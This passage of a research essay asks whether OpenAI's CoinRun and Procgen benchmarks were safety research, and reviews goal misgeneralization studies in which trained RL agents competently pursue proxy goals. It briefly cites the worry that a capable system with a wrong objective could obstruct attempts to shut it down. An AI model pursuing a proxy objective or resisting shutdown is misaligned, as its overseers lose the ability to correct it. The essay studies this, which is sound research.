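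Earlier work by CoinRun co-authors Schulman and Klimov supports the same classification. Both co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced PPO. MIT Technology Review's 2018 profile *John Schulman, 30* sums up Schulman's work as training AI to be "smarter and better" and reports that he liked Sonic as a test of how well new algorithms transfer skills to new situations. The profile appeared a few months before CoinRun, which he and his colleagues built for the same purpose.

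### The contrast with Safety Gym

OpenAI did release a set of RL environments as safety research in this period. It announced *Safety Gym* (2019) on November 21, twelve days before Procgen. In Safety Gym, a simulated robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box in a space cluttered with dangerous areas and fragile objects, including small blocks called vases. OpenAI wanted to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they are still learning. Trial and error is harmless in a simulator, but a factory robot that starts by moving at random could hit someone.

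The accompanying paper is by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They give each environment two separate signals. The agent earns reward for progress on its task, and it incurs a cost of 1 at every step on which it does something unsafe, such as touching a vase. Training then has to solve a constrained problem:

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

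Here π is the policy, J_r(π) is its expected total reward over an episode, J_c(π) is its expected total cost, and d is a limit that a person chooses. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and sets it too low, the car may earn more by driving recklessly. With a constraint, the designer decides how many collisions are acceptable, and the training process raises the fine until the car stays within that limit.

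Ray and colleagues averaged results over the 18 environments with constraints and scaled them so that ordinary PPO, which ignores the constraints, scored 1 on each measure. PPO with an adjustable penalty scored 0.026 for exceeding the limit and 0.24 for reward, so it almost stopped breaking the constraints but gave up about three quarters of its task reward. Because Safety Gym measures reward and constraint violations separately, a researcher can see when an agent is good at its task but unsafe.

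CoinRun has no second signal, so an agent that runs into an obstacle and dies gets nothing for the level, the same as an agent that stands still until time runs out. The difference between these failures matters to anyone worried about accidents, because a cleaning robot that charges ahead in an unfamiliar room might hurt somebody, while one that stops is only a nuisance.

The two groups knew each other's work. OpenAI thanks Cobbe and Hilton for feedback on the paper in the Safety Gym announcement, and thanks Ray and Achiam in the Procgen announcement. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues treat Safety Gym as a related benchmark with a different purpose. They describe it as a suite for "studying safe exploration and constrained RL" and add that its random layouts require agents to generalize, although generalization is not its explicit focus. VentureBeat made a similar distinction when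 it reported on Procgen's release. It covered Procgen as a test of generalization and mentioned Safety Gym near the end of the article as OpenAI's tool for developing AI that respects safety constraints.

Procgen's lack of a stated safety motive is hard to explain as an oversight. Two of its four authors had commented on a paper about RL safety not long before they released the benchmark, and OpenAI was plainly willing to put "safety" in the name of a set of RL environments. Procgen still describes its environments in terms of generalization, efficiency and capability.

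### The case for robustness research

The Safety Gym paper also contains the best evidence for the opposite view. Ray and colleagues write that they share the concern, raised in the CoinRun paper, about benchmarks that agents can master with little or no generalization. They call this "of special interest for safety, where robustness to distributional shift is a key issue", and they cite the 2016 agenda, which includes distributional shift among its five problems. Their remedy, randomizing the layout at the start of every episode, resembles CoinRun's. Dario Amodei, one of the paper's three authors, was also a lead author of the agenda.

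This is the closest OpenAI came in print to calling CoinRun safety research, but it still falls well short of that. Elsewhere in the paper, Ray and colleagues describe CoinRun as a platform for studying "generalization and transfer in RL". In the Safety Gym announcement, made almost a year after CoinRun's release, OpenAI lists distributional shift among the problems it still hopes to investigate with Safety Gym's tools. If the researchers thought CoinRun had already made a start on the problem, this would have been a natural place to mention it.

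However, the robustness reading can rest on how the failures happen rather than on what anyone said. Amodei and colleagues trace one group of accidents to "insufficient or poorly curated training data" in systems whose objective is correct. CoinRun agents seem to fail in this way. In the main experiment, agents with the same network, reward and amount of training did better on unseen levels when their training levels were more varied. These failures are harmless, but the 2016 agenda includes many proposals for studying accidents in harmless settings first.

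Building RL environments for this purpose would also have fit what OpenAI had said in 2016. Amodei and colleagues had argued that distributional shift becomes more complicated in RL, where an agent's actions affect the situations it encounters next. When OpenAI announced the agenda, it said that some of the problems were already being added to OpenAI Gym, its toolkit of RL environments.

Even the announcement's talk of transfer to "novel situations" can support this reading, because safety researchers used similar language. The robustness researcher Dan Hendrycks noted that people in the safety community sometimes say "transfer learning" when they mean robustness to a change in the data. His comment appears in the issue of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, that highlighted Safety Gym. A commenter replied under the same issue that transfer learning suggests the researcher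 knows both the first and second settings in advance, whereas distributional shift also covers an agent that wanders into a new part of its environment through its own actions. On that usage, CoinRun looks more like transfer, since the researchers decided which levels came first and which came later.

The most interesting evidence for the robustness reading comes from Schulman's later work. He co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a successor to the 2016 agenda. It divides the field into robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying them), alignment (steering systems towards human values) and systemic safety (addressing the wider setting, such as computer security). According to the paper, its treatment of robustness extends themes from the 2016 agenda. Schulman is the only person who co-wrote both agendas and both benchmark papers.

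Several of the recommendations seem to describe procedural generation. Hendrycks and colleagues want more environments that stress-test systems until they fail, and they suggest using simulated data. They also argue that systems become more robust through experience with unusual situations, including ones that ordinary training data barely represents, so researchers should look for new sources of data on these situations.

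But when Hendrycks and colleagues refer to "existing robustness benchmarks", they cite three other works. One measures how image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures, another collects shifts found in real-world data, and the third compares several kinds of shift in image recognition. They cite CoinRun a paragraph later, as an example of an interactive environment, and suggest that such environments could simulate random shocks that permanently change what happens afterwards. CoinRun has no such shocks. They don't cite the Procgen paper. With Schulman as a coauthor, they could easily have claimed CoinRun as early robustness research, but they didn't.

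Hilton, who joined the project for Procgen, also went on to safety research. He co-authored TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of whether language models repeat common human misconceptions. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it in their discussion of honest AI and thank Hilton for feedback. Schulman also moved further toward safety research. According to the biographical article *John Schulman*, he announced in August 2024 that he was joining Anthropic, partly to concentrate on alignment, and in February 2025 that he was leaving for Thinking Machines Lab. Stanford HAI's *John Schulman*, a profile from his time at Anthropic, lists scalable oversight, another of the five problems from 2016, among his interests.

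These researchers' biographies can show that they cared about safety, but not that a particular project was about it. Schulman also helped invent PPO and led the creation of ChatGPT, and few people would call either one safety research just because he worked on it. In late 2019, OpenAI released two benchmarks within a few weeks of each other, one co-written by Amodei and the other by Schulman. Both men had co-written the 2016 agenda, but only Amodei's benchmark came with an explicit safety purpose.

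A defender of the robustness reading could reply that the team had a safety motive and left it out because RL researchers weren't interested. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Schulman co-wrote, is a partial but weak precedent. In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and a co-author explain that the paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. But the paper has "safety" in its title and discusses accidents throughout. Saying less about how bad accidents might get is a much smaller omission than not mentioning safety.

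### The case for a neutral instrument

The instrument reading treats CoinRun and Procgen as a level generator with scoring rules, so the kind of research they belong to depends on the experiment they are used in. The previous two readings instead classify the benchmarks by who made them.

Procgen's design supports this. Cobbe and colleagues describe how to use the same games to test more than generalization and sample efficiency. They tested exploration in experiments with a single difficult level. To test memory in games including Maze and Heist, researchers can make the world larger or hide most of it from the agent. OpenAI released the code, so anyone could add variations that Cobbe and colleagues had not thought of. From 2021, safety researchers did this by changing where objects such as the coin appear.

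*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* comes close to drawing the same division between the tool and the research. Hendrycks and colleagues cite CoinRun only as an environment. For an example of a safety failure, they cite one of the papers that altered the games (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021). They call this failure a competent error, in which an agent skillfully carries out the wrong routine, and illustrate it with a digital assistant that knows how to book flights with a credit card but books one to the wrong city.

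This reading may count too much as safety research. Safety Gym runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and nobody thinks that this made MuJoCo safety research. The agents that kept to Safety Gym's limits most closely used modified versions of PPO and of TRPO, an older algorithm that Schulman had also helped to develop. If use by safety researchers were enough, both algorithms would count as safety research, and so would much of RL. Someone could defend the narrower claim that the altered games are safety research and the original benchmarks merely made them possible. That seems right, but it leaves the work of 2018 and 2019 unclassified.

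The benchmark also probably wasn't neutral when OpenAI released it. A level generator alone may not favor any research goal, but OpenAI published this one with a score, a standard training set and an invitation to do better. The organizers of the 2020 competition then ranked teams by that score. Researchers who accepted the invitation worked on making RL agents play more games well from less experience, because that raised the score. Anyone who wanted to know whether an agent could recognize an unfamiliar level, or fail harmlessly on it, would have had to design a new test.

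### Where the readings part

These readings differ on three questions, and the first is whether the test levels involved a distributional shift at all. Cobbe and colleagues write in the CoinRun paper that training and test levels are "drawn from the same distribution". Taken literally, this means that they measured in-distribution generalization, which seriously weakens the robustness reading. Yet Ray and colleagues offered randomized layouts as a response to distributional shift, though they didn't separate training layouts from test layouts. Either they were using the term loosely, or they thought that practice on varied layouts prepares an agent for other kinds of change.

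The robustness reading depends on better generalization making agents safer, and people in the safety community disagreed about related questions. In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks discussed image classifiers trained on between 100 million and a billion pictures instead of about one million. They held up much better when the data changed, which some safety researchers had doubted more data alone could achieve. If robustness comes mostly from scale, it will tend to increase along with capability. In the same issue, Rohin Shah, the newsletter's editor, wrote that he usually worries more about a system that has different goals from people and is plotting against them than about one that doesn't know what they don't want. A system with the wrong goals could become more dangerous by generalizing well.

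Finally, the classification depends on whether safety research is defined by its aim or its effects. Hendrycks and colleagues define it by its aim, which is to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term and extreme risks. By that standard, the lack of any safety motive in two papers and two announcements counts heavily against classifying the benchmarks as safety research. If effects are what matter, the missing motive counts for much less, and the answer depends on what RL researchers and safety researchers did with the games.

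## Were the test levels a distributional shift?

The test levels were not a distributional shift, at least not in Amodei and colleagues' sense of the term. The levels in a CoinRun or Procgen test are new to the agent, but they come from the same generator, with the same settings, as the training levels. The tests therefore measure how much an agent loses by having practiced on too few levels, not how well it handles a different kind of level. But there are decent arguments for the opposite answer, and they show that failures without any shift can matter for safety too.

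### One source for both sets of levels

Let P be the distribution of seeds. In CoinRun, each of the 2³² seeds is equally likely. A researcher draws N seeds from P, written s₁ to s_N, and trains an agent on the levels they produce. For a policy π, let V(π, s) be its return, meaning its average total reward per episode, on the level with seed s. Two averages matter:

- the average return on the training set, V_train(π) = (1/N) · [V(π, s₁) + … + V(π, s_N)]
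- the expected return under P, V_P(π) = E[V(π, s)], where s is a random seed from P

The generalization gap is V_train(π) − V_P(π). Four billion levels are too many to play, so Cobbe and colleagues estimated V_P(π) from a sample of unseen levels.

Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the gap would be zero on average if someone had chosen the policy before drawing the seeds. But training fits the policy to those N levels, so the gap is usually positive. Bertran and colleagues show that the average size of the gap is at most √(2C²·I/N). C is the width of the range of possible returns. I is the mutual information between the training levels and the policy, which is roughly how much a person could infer about the levels by inspecting the policy. For a fixed value of I, quadrupling the number of levels halves the bound.

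Their CoinRun experiments suggest what fitting to a sample looks like. Agents trained on 500 levels seemed to play like speedrunners, who might take a running jump because they already know the landing is safe. This saves time on a familiar level, but caution helps on a new one. An agent trained on unlimited levels took an average of 4.65 more steps to finish the same training levels, although the difference varied a lot.

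Distributional shift brings in another distribution, here called Q, which corresponds to p* in the 2016 agenda. The total loss in going from the training levels to Q has two parts:

V_train(π) − V_Q(π) = [V_train(π) − V_P(π)] + [V_P(π) − V_Q(π)]

The left bracket is the generalization gap, which comes from sampling, and the right bracket is the loss from the shift. CoinRun and Procgen measure the generalization gap. Drawing more levels from P can shrink that gap almost to nothing, but it may not reduce the loss from the shift at all.

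In CoinRun, the training and test distributions were identical, yet agents trained on a few hundred levels still failed on many new ones. The agenda's complaint that most systems perform reliably only when the two distributions are identical therefore looks too mild here.

### Two policies with the same score

Two possible policies for CoinRun are "go to the coin", which heads for the coin wherever it is, and "go right", which runs to the far end of the level and ignores the coin. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, both policies survive the obstacles on the same 95 percent of levels.

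In the original game the coin always lies at the far right, so both policies collect it on the same levels, and V(π, s) is the same for both on every seed. Both score 95 percent in training and in the test, so each has a generalization gap of zero. Their scores would be equal even if the test used all four billion levels.

Now let Q be a distribution in which the coin can be anywhere the agent can reach. "Go to the coin" still scores 95 percent, assuming the new positions are no harder to reach. "Go right" gets the coin only when the coin is in its path. If that happens on 40 percent of the levels it survives, it scores 0.95 × 0.40, or 38 percent, which is 57 points lower than before. If the coin moves in only a fraction q of levels, "go right" scores 95 − 57q percent.

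| Levels with a moved coin | "Go to the coin" | "Go right" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| 2 percent | 95 | 93.9 | 1.1 |
| 50 percent | 95 | 66.5 | 28.5 |
| All | 95 | 38 | 57 |

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of this example. It compares the true goal with a proxy goal that matches it in training but may not match it later. A level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Other levels can distinguish the two goals, and a proxy-distinguishing shift occurs when such levels are rarer in training than in later use. For the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the far end", the original CoinRun has practically no distinguishing levels in either the training set or the test set.

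They also prove that a few distinguishing levels in training may not be enough to rule out a policy that pursues the proxy. If returns are scaled from 0 to 1 and training accepts any policy within ε of the best possible score, some such policy will pass whenever the share of distinguishing levels in training is at most ε. In the table, a training process that tolerates a loss of two points would accept "go right" even with 2 percent of the coins moved.

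The theorem covers only what *can* happen, so finding out which policy an agent actually learns takes an experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on the usual levels and then moved the coins. The agents generally ran past them.

### Arguments for calling it a shift

An agent trained on 100 levels will meet unfamiliar things in the next thousand. Kirk and colleagues describe Procgen's easy setting as sampling uniformly from 200 fixed seeds in training and from all seeds in testing. Under that description, the training distribution p₀ differs from the test distribution p*.

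But the distance between the training distribution and the full distribution hardly changes with the number of training levels. A standard measure of that distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Between N equally likely seeds and all 2³², it is 1 − N/2³², which is 0.99999998 for 100 levels and 0.999996 for 16,000. Both are close to the maximum of 1. Yet CoinRun's generalization gap fell from about 33 points to less than 2 over that range. The larger training set was a better sample of the levels, although it still contained almost none of them.

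Seeds may be the wrong thing to count, since two seeds can produce very similar levels. Comparing the images that the agent sees would be more sensible, but the difference between training and test images shrinks as the researcher draws more training levels from P, so it is again a sampling gap. Defining the distributions by fixed seeds would also make every held-out test in machine learning a distributional shift, even one on a random half of a photo collection. Kirk and colleagues instead class Procgen as a test on the same distribution, and Langosco and colleagues likewise describe it as a suite for studying "generalization to within-distribution tasks".

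*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) better supports the opposite answer. It describes a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. The robot can peek through the window of each enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a map. With enough practice it reads the map of every training zoo perfectly, so training favors the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if that happens more than 5 percent of the time, peeking would have been better. The map still contains the answer, but the robot in effect lacks information because it has seen too few maps to read a new one reliably.

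They tested the idea with pictures of clothing. The agent guesses what a picture shows, loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. An agent trained with DQN would keep repeating the same wrong guess. Another agent, which moved on to its next-best guess after each mistake, did equally well in training and better on new pictures.

This is close to what worried Amodei and colleagues, who wanted systems to recognize their own ignorance. It is good evidence that a test without a shift can expose a system's failure to do so. However, Ghosh and colleagues are explicit that the problem arises even when the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. Their work gives a reason to take sampling failures seriously, but not to classify them as failures under distributional shift.

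Real deployments also go beyond the training data. Kirk and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where every patient is a new case. Even if next year's patients resemble last year's, a system trained on too few patients could hurt somebody, so it seems that in-distribution failures can be safety problems. But many deployments also differ in kind from training. Kirk and colleagues mention robots that move from simulation to the real world, and cars that drive in cities or weather they did not train in. A small generalization gap in CoinRun's sense doesn't show that a system will handle such changes. OpenAI could also close the gap by generating more levels, but a carmaker can't collect more examples of conditions it hasn't encountered.

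The last argument is that training on varied levels resembles the agenda's proposal to train on many distributions at once. There is a resemblance, because CoinRun's generator picks one of three difficulties with equal probability. P is therefore the mixture (P₁ + P₂ + P₃)/3, and one could say the agents trained on three distributions. But the agenda paired that proposal with stress tests on very different distributions, and OpenAI tested its agents on the same mixture. Training on difficulties 1 and 2 and testing on 3 would have been much closer to what the agenda proposed.

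OpenAI's researchers knew of such tests. Their CoinRun paper describes a 2018 study by Justesen and others that varied the difficulty between training and testing, and another by Packer and others that trained and tested agents on different ranges of the environments' parameters. Procgen has separate easy and hard distributions, but in the experiments that Cobbe and colleagues recommend, agents train and test on the same one. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) later used CoinRun for roughly this kind of stress test, with 500 levels for training and harder ones for testing.

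### Knowing when it is failing

Even if the test levels had been a distributional shift, the benchmarks would not have covered the agenda's second requirement, that a model detect when it is performing badly. CoinRun and Procgen report average returns. An agent can't decline a level, ask for help or state its confidence, and being able to do these things wouldn't improve its score.

Part of what such a test requires was already available, because PPO agents normally learn to estimate future reward alongside the policy. A researcher could compare that estimate at the start of each unseen level with the reward the agent went on to earn. Suppose two agents each solve 67 percent of unseen levels, but one's estimates imply a 99 percent success rate and the other's imply 67 percent. They would get the same CoinRun score, even though the first is badly overconfident and the second has, at least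 on average, roughly the calibration that the agenda called for in speech recognizers. The policy's action probabilities are a poor substitute for the reward estimate, since an agent may assign equal probability to two moves because both are safe.

Procgen can still be useful for developing agents that handle their own uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues trained a group of policies together to approximate the best behavior for an agent that is unsure which environment it is in. This raised scores on several Procgen games, though the benchmark measured only the return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to 2024 work by Trinh and others that is closer to the agenda, in which an agent detects that a situation is unfamiliar and can accept a penalty to ask an expert.

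### Stricter tests

Kirk and colleagues sort generalization tests by what the researcher can control. In Procgen, the seed determines everything about a level, so the only real choice is whether to train on one seed, a small set or practically all of them. Procgen's generalization test uses a small set. This makes it stricter than training on practically every seed and holding a few back, which mostly checks that the agent hasn't memorized its levels.

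Other environments let the researcher set individual factors. Kirk and colleagues use friction and gravity as an example. In training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The test can then be more or less distant from training:

| Friction | Gravity | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Interpolation: within the range of training |
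| 0.5 | 0.5 | Combinatorial interpolation: familiar values in a new combination |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation: a value outside the range of training |

Extrapolation is the hardest, especially when a factor's values have no order, as with color schemes. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard RL methods to get entirely unseen values right. Moving CoinRun's coin is extrapolation, because the coin's position has only one value in training. Kirk and colleagues conclude that benchmarks controlled only by seeds are most useful for checking improvements in standard RL algorithms, which fits the capabilities reading of Procgen rather well. For new benchmarks, they recommend combining generated levels with factors the researcher can set.

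*Building2Building* (2026) still lists Procgen among the main benchmarks for generalization in RL, but many newer tests change the distribution on purpose. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), goals and obstacles are mostly near the center in training and mostly near the edges in testing. The test probability of a position at distance d from the center is proportional to exp(αd), so with α = 0.5, a position four units further out is about 7.4 times as likely. The paper classifies new settings within the same family of tasks as unseen but in distribution, and CoinRun's test levels fit that category.

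Other researchers change what the agent sees. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) counts a test as out of distribution when the task stays the same but the distracting noise comes from a new distribution, such as background videos from another dataset. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests simulated driving in lighting and weather that never occur in training.

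*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses environments built on DistShift, a small grid-world task. DistShift comes from the AI safety gridworlds that Leike and others published at DeepMind in 2017. So safety researchers had an RL test of distributional shift, under that name, a year before CoinRun.

The terminology still varies. In *TAPE*, Pan (2026) trains agents to set every cell in a row of 32 binary cells to 0. At each step the agent flips one cell, and then a hidden rule updates the whole row. Pan tests the agents on rules they weren't trained on and calls those rules out of distribution. By that definition, CoinRun's unseen seeds would also be out of distribution.

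In Pan's main experiment, though, the procedure for splitting the rules selects for diversity instead of splitting them randomly, and 22 of the 30 test rules were chaotic. PPO did poorly on both sets, and its success rate fell from 7.0 percent on training rules to 4.2 percent on test rules. Some of that drop may have occurred because the test rules were harder, not because they were unfamiliar. A planner that knew the true rule but could search only a limited number of moves succeeded 18.7 percent of the time.

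Training can also improve performance on nearby cases while worsening it on distant ones. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) used RL to train language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on 2,000 problems with similar meanings. Both models improved on similar problems. The gains shrank as the test problems became less similar, and the training made the models worse on the most distant ones.

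## Does generalizing a skill also generalize the goal?

An agent can score low on an unfamiliar level because it hits an obstacle and dies, or because it crosses the level skillfully but ends up somewhere its designers didn't want it to go. In CoinRun, it gets no reward either way. The difference matters for classifying the benchmarks, because training on varied levels should reduce the first kind of failure but may not reduce the second.

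### Two kinds of robustness

Safety researchers drew this distinction in 2019, two years before anyone clearly demonstrated it in trained agents. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a report by Evan Hubinger, Vlad Mikulik and three co-authors, considers what happens if training produces a system that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible actions for the ones that best serve some objective. A chess program that compares possible moves works like this. The report calls a learned system of this kind a mesa-optimizer. Training favors systems that perform well on the designer's objective, but the mesa-optimizer's own objective could be a different one that happened to produce the same behavior in training.

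*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note that grew out of the same work, recommends describing robustness with two quantities instead of one: how well a system's capabilities hold up in new situations, and how well its objective still matches the one it was trained on. A system that stays capable while its objective goes wrong may be more dangerous than one that stops working, because it could, for instance, obstruct attempts to shut it down. Mikulik writes that for some systems total confusion might be preferable. A single scale can't represent this, because more robustness on it is always better.

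Mikulik also concedes that neither quantity has an obvious measure, since an ordinary test score falls in both cases. One reader suggested measuring capability by inferring from the system's behavior which reward it seems to pursue, training a new system until it does equally well by that reward, and counting the training steps. Other readers disagreed about an image classifier that fails to recognize a panda. One called this a capability failure, and another asked why it wasn't a failure of the objective "classify pandas accurately".

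Hubinger soon proposed training an agent on mazes where a green arrow marks the exit, then testing it in a larger maze with the arrow away from the exit. If the agent got lost, its capabilities had failed to generalize. If it competently found its way to the arrow, its capabilities had generalized but its objective hadn't.

Hubinger warned that the demonstration would be too easy if two goals were exactly equivalent throughout training, because nobody should be surprised when the agent then picks the wrong one. Hubinger also thought the agent would have to search internally, so that it had an objective that could go wrong. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah liked the proposal but did not expect any part of the network to compute an objective. Shah thought learned rules of thumb that happened to fit the pursuit of a proxy would be enough, and also wanted a more complex environment, such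 as Minecraft.

A few days after Hubinger's post, Matthew Barnett described a maze containing keys and chests. The agent earns reward for opening a chest, which uses up a key. If keys are scarce in training, grabbing every key is a good habit, and the agent may keep it in mazes where keys are plentiful. Barnett compared this to the human craving for calories, which served people well when food was scarce. Shah thought that even the systems of the time would probably behave this way when achieving the real objective required doing something else first.

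A team of five finally ran the experiments at AI Safety Camp, the program that had brought them together. Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco had each thought of demonstrating the failure, and Lee Sharkey suggested using Procgen and came up with the CoinRun test. The team described its results in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) and presented an expanded paper at ICML, a machine learning conference (Langosco and colleagues, 2022). In the second paper, they renamed "objective robustness failure" to "goal misgeneralization", a term Shah had proposed.

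Procgen suited Koch and colleagues because a wrong goal can be detected only in an agent that remains competent. They argue that the training levels must be varied enough to teach skills that still work when the environment changes, since agents otherwise tend to memorize simple sequences of moves. There must also be a proxy that roughly tracks the reward in training but diverges from it in the test. They expected agents to favor proxies that are simpler than the true goal, easier to predict, or available more often than a rare reward.

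### Running past the coin

The team trained a PPO agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the far right. In OpenAI's 2018 experiments, the generalization gap had almost vanished by 16,000 levels, so the agent had plenty of variety to learn from. The team then tested it on new levels where the coin could be anywhere reachable. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, sometimes hitting the coin by accident.

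An agent can collect a moved coin by accident, so its collection rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about repairing the failure, provides one. An agent with the same amount of training collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A script that takes no input from the screen, and picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down, collected it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points is small, and it needn't come from pursuing the coin, because dodging obstacles also keeps an agent alive longer.

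Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random place 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent of the time. They tested all of them with the coin always in a random place, and counted two kinds of failure:

- In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level.
- In a goal failure, the agent misses the coin and reaches the end.

Goal failures became rarer as the share of randomly placed coins rose, and most of the drop came at small shares. A reader pointed out under the team's forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), that failures were about a third as common at 2 percent as at zero.

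That is a large effect for such a weak incentive. If an agent that ignores the coin still collects 59 percent of moved coins, then collecting all of them would raise its score on those levels by at most 41 percentage points. With 2 percent of coins moved, its average training score would rise by at most 0.02 × 41, or about 0.8 percentage points. Yet the agents mostly learned to collect moved coins, presumably because an agent gets no reward on a level where it misses the coin.

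The same reader noticed that capability failures became more common as goal failures declined, so total failures fell by less than goal failures did. One guess is that the agent learns from a few randomly placed coins that running right isn't enough, but gets too little practice at steering.

The team also tested an agent from a 2020 study by Procgen co-author Jacob Hilton and others, and it ran past the coin in the same way. Hilton commented under the team's post that there was "no doubt" the CoinRun agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. But he pointed out that the 2020 agent had trained on the original CoinRun, with its painted speed squares, while the team's test levels came from the Procgen version. That agent therefore faced other changes besides the coin.

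### Cheese, gems and keys

Procgen's Maze normally places the cheese at random, so the team had to remove that variety to create a proxy. They trained an agent with the cheese always in the top right corner, then tested it on the original game. The agent went to the top right corner and ignored the cheese.

In both CoinRun and this maze the proxy was a position, and the team suspected that agents preferred it because moving in one direction is simple. In a second maze experiment, position could not be the proxy because the agent trained on mazes with a yellow gem in a random place. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, it went to the star in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it mostly followed color over shape.

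This choice is a mistake only if the designer wanted gems rather than yellow things. The experiment shows that when a reward fits more than one goal, the agent will still favor one, and nobody can tell which from the reward alone. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) re-examined the result and traced apparent preferences to the color channel (red, green or blue) that a network happens to use to detect the goal object. An agent that relies on the green channel, for example, would see a pure yellow star and miss a pure red gem. The paper also suggests that the agent's behavior can depend on the random seed of the training run, so the 89 percent may describe one agent better than it describes agents in general.

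For the last experiment, the team built Barnett's maze by modifying Heist, another Procgen game. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its inventory, which was displayed in the corner of the screen.

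The team describes the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A reader suggested "collect all the keys, then open all the chests" instead, which would be a much milder failure. It would still reduce the agent's discounted reward, because the training algorithm multiplied rewards by 0.999 for each step of delay. A chest opened 100 steps later is worth 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent, of its original value.

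Keys and Chests comes closest to what Hubinger had asked for. The agent earned a reward each time it opened a chest but never for collecting a key, so its training at least distinguished the proxy from the true goal. In CoinRun and the first maze, the two were perfectly matched in training.

### The critic and the wall

In a PPO agent, the policy, called the actor, chooses actions, and the critic estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The CoinRun critic may therefore have learned to value the coin without the actor learning to pursue it.

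The 2022 version of the paper tests this by running the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic had learned to associate reward with the place where the coin usually was.

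The team then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent maximizing that estimate would have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

The critic therefore favored something like "be at the wall", while the actor's behavior fitted "move right". The researchers call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They add that an actor could misgeneralize like this even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation. In that case, inspecting an agent's value estimates might not reveal its goal.

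### When a policy counts as having a goal

The 2021 paper takes its notion of a goal from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. On this view, an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict its behavior, whether or not anything inside it represents the goal. This definition is easy to apply to CoinRun but rather vague. The 2022 version adds a formal definition, based on a 2018 method by Laurent Orseau and others.

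The method compares two explanations of an episode's trajectory τ. Under one explanation, the policy is an "agent" that chooses actions to achieve some goal R. Under the other, it is a "device", a fixed table that assigns an action to each observation. Nobody knows which goal or which table is the right one, so each explanation averages over many candidates:

- p_agt(τ) = Σ η(R) · p(τ | R), summed over possible goals R
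- p_dev(τ) = Σ η(d) · p(τ | d), summed over possible devices d

Here η is the prior weight of each candidate, and p(τ | R) is the probability that a policy pursuing R, with some random errors, would produce the trajectory. If both explanations are initially equally likely, the probability that the policy is an agent is p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)). Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy earns little reward in the new setting and the agent explanation still fits its behavior better. If the device explanation fits better, the low reward reflects a capability failure, which Langosco and colleagues produced in CoinRun by changing the image contrast.

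The team tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, where the possible goals were the squares a policy could reach. The devices were deliberately crude and observed only the type of square in front of them. The researchers scripted four kinds of behavior and computed the probability that each came from an agent.

| Scripted behavior | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortest path to the usual goal square, where the goal still is | 0.9999 |
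| Takes the shortest path to the usual goal square after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from a new starting point unless it hits a memorized path | 0.0674 |
| Takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |

The method correctly separates a policy that heads for the wrong square from one that is lost. But the researchers wrote these behaviors to match the categories, so the check shows that the definition works in clear cases, not whether trained agents fall into those categories. They did not run the calculation on CoinRun, and they acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments, that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that some systems, such as groups of agents, don't fit the division into agents and devices.

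### A replication at DeepMind

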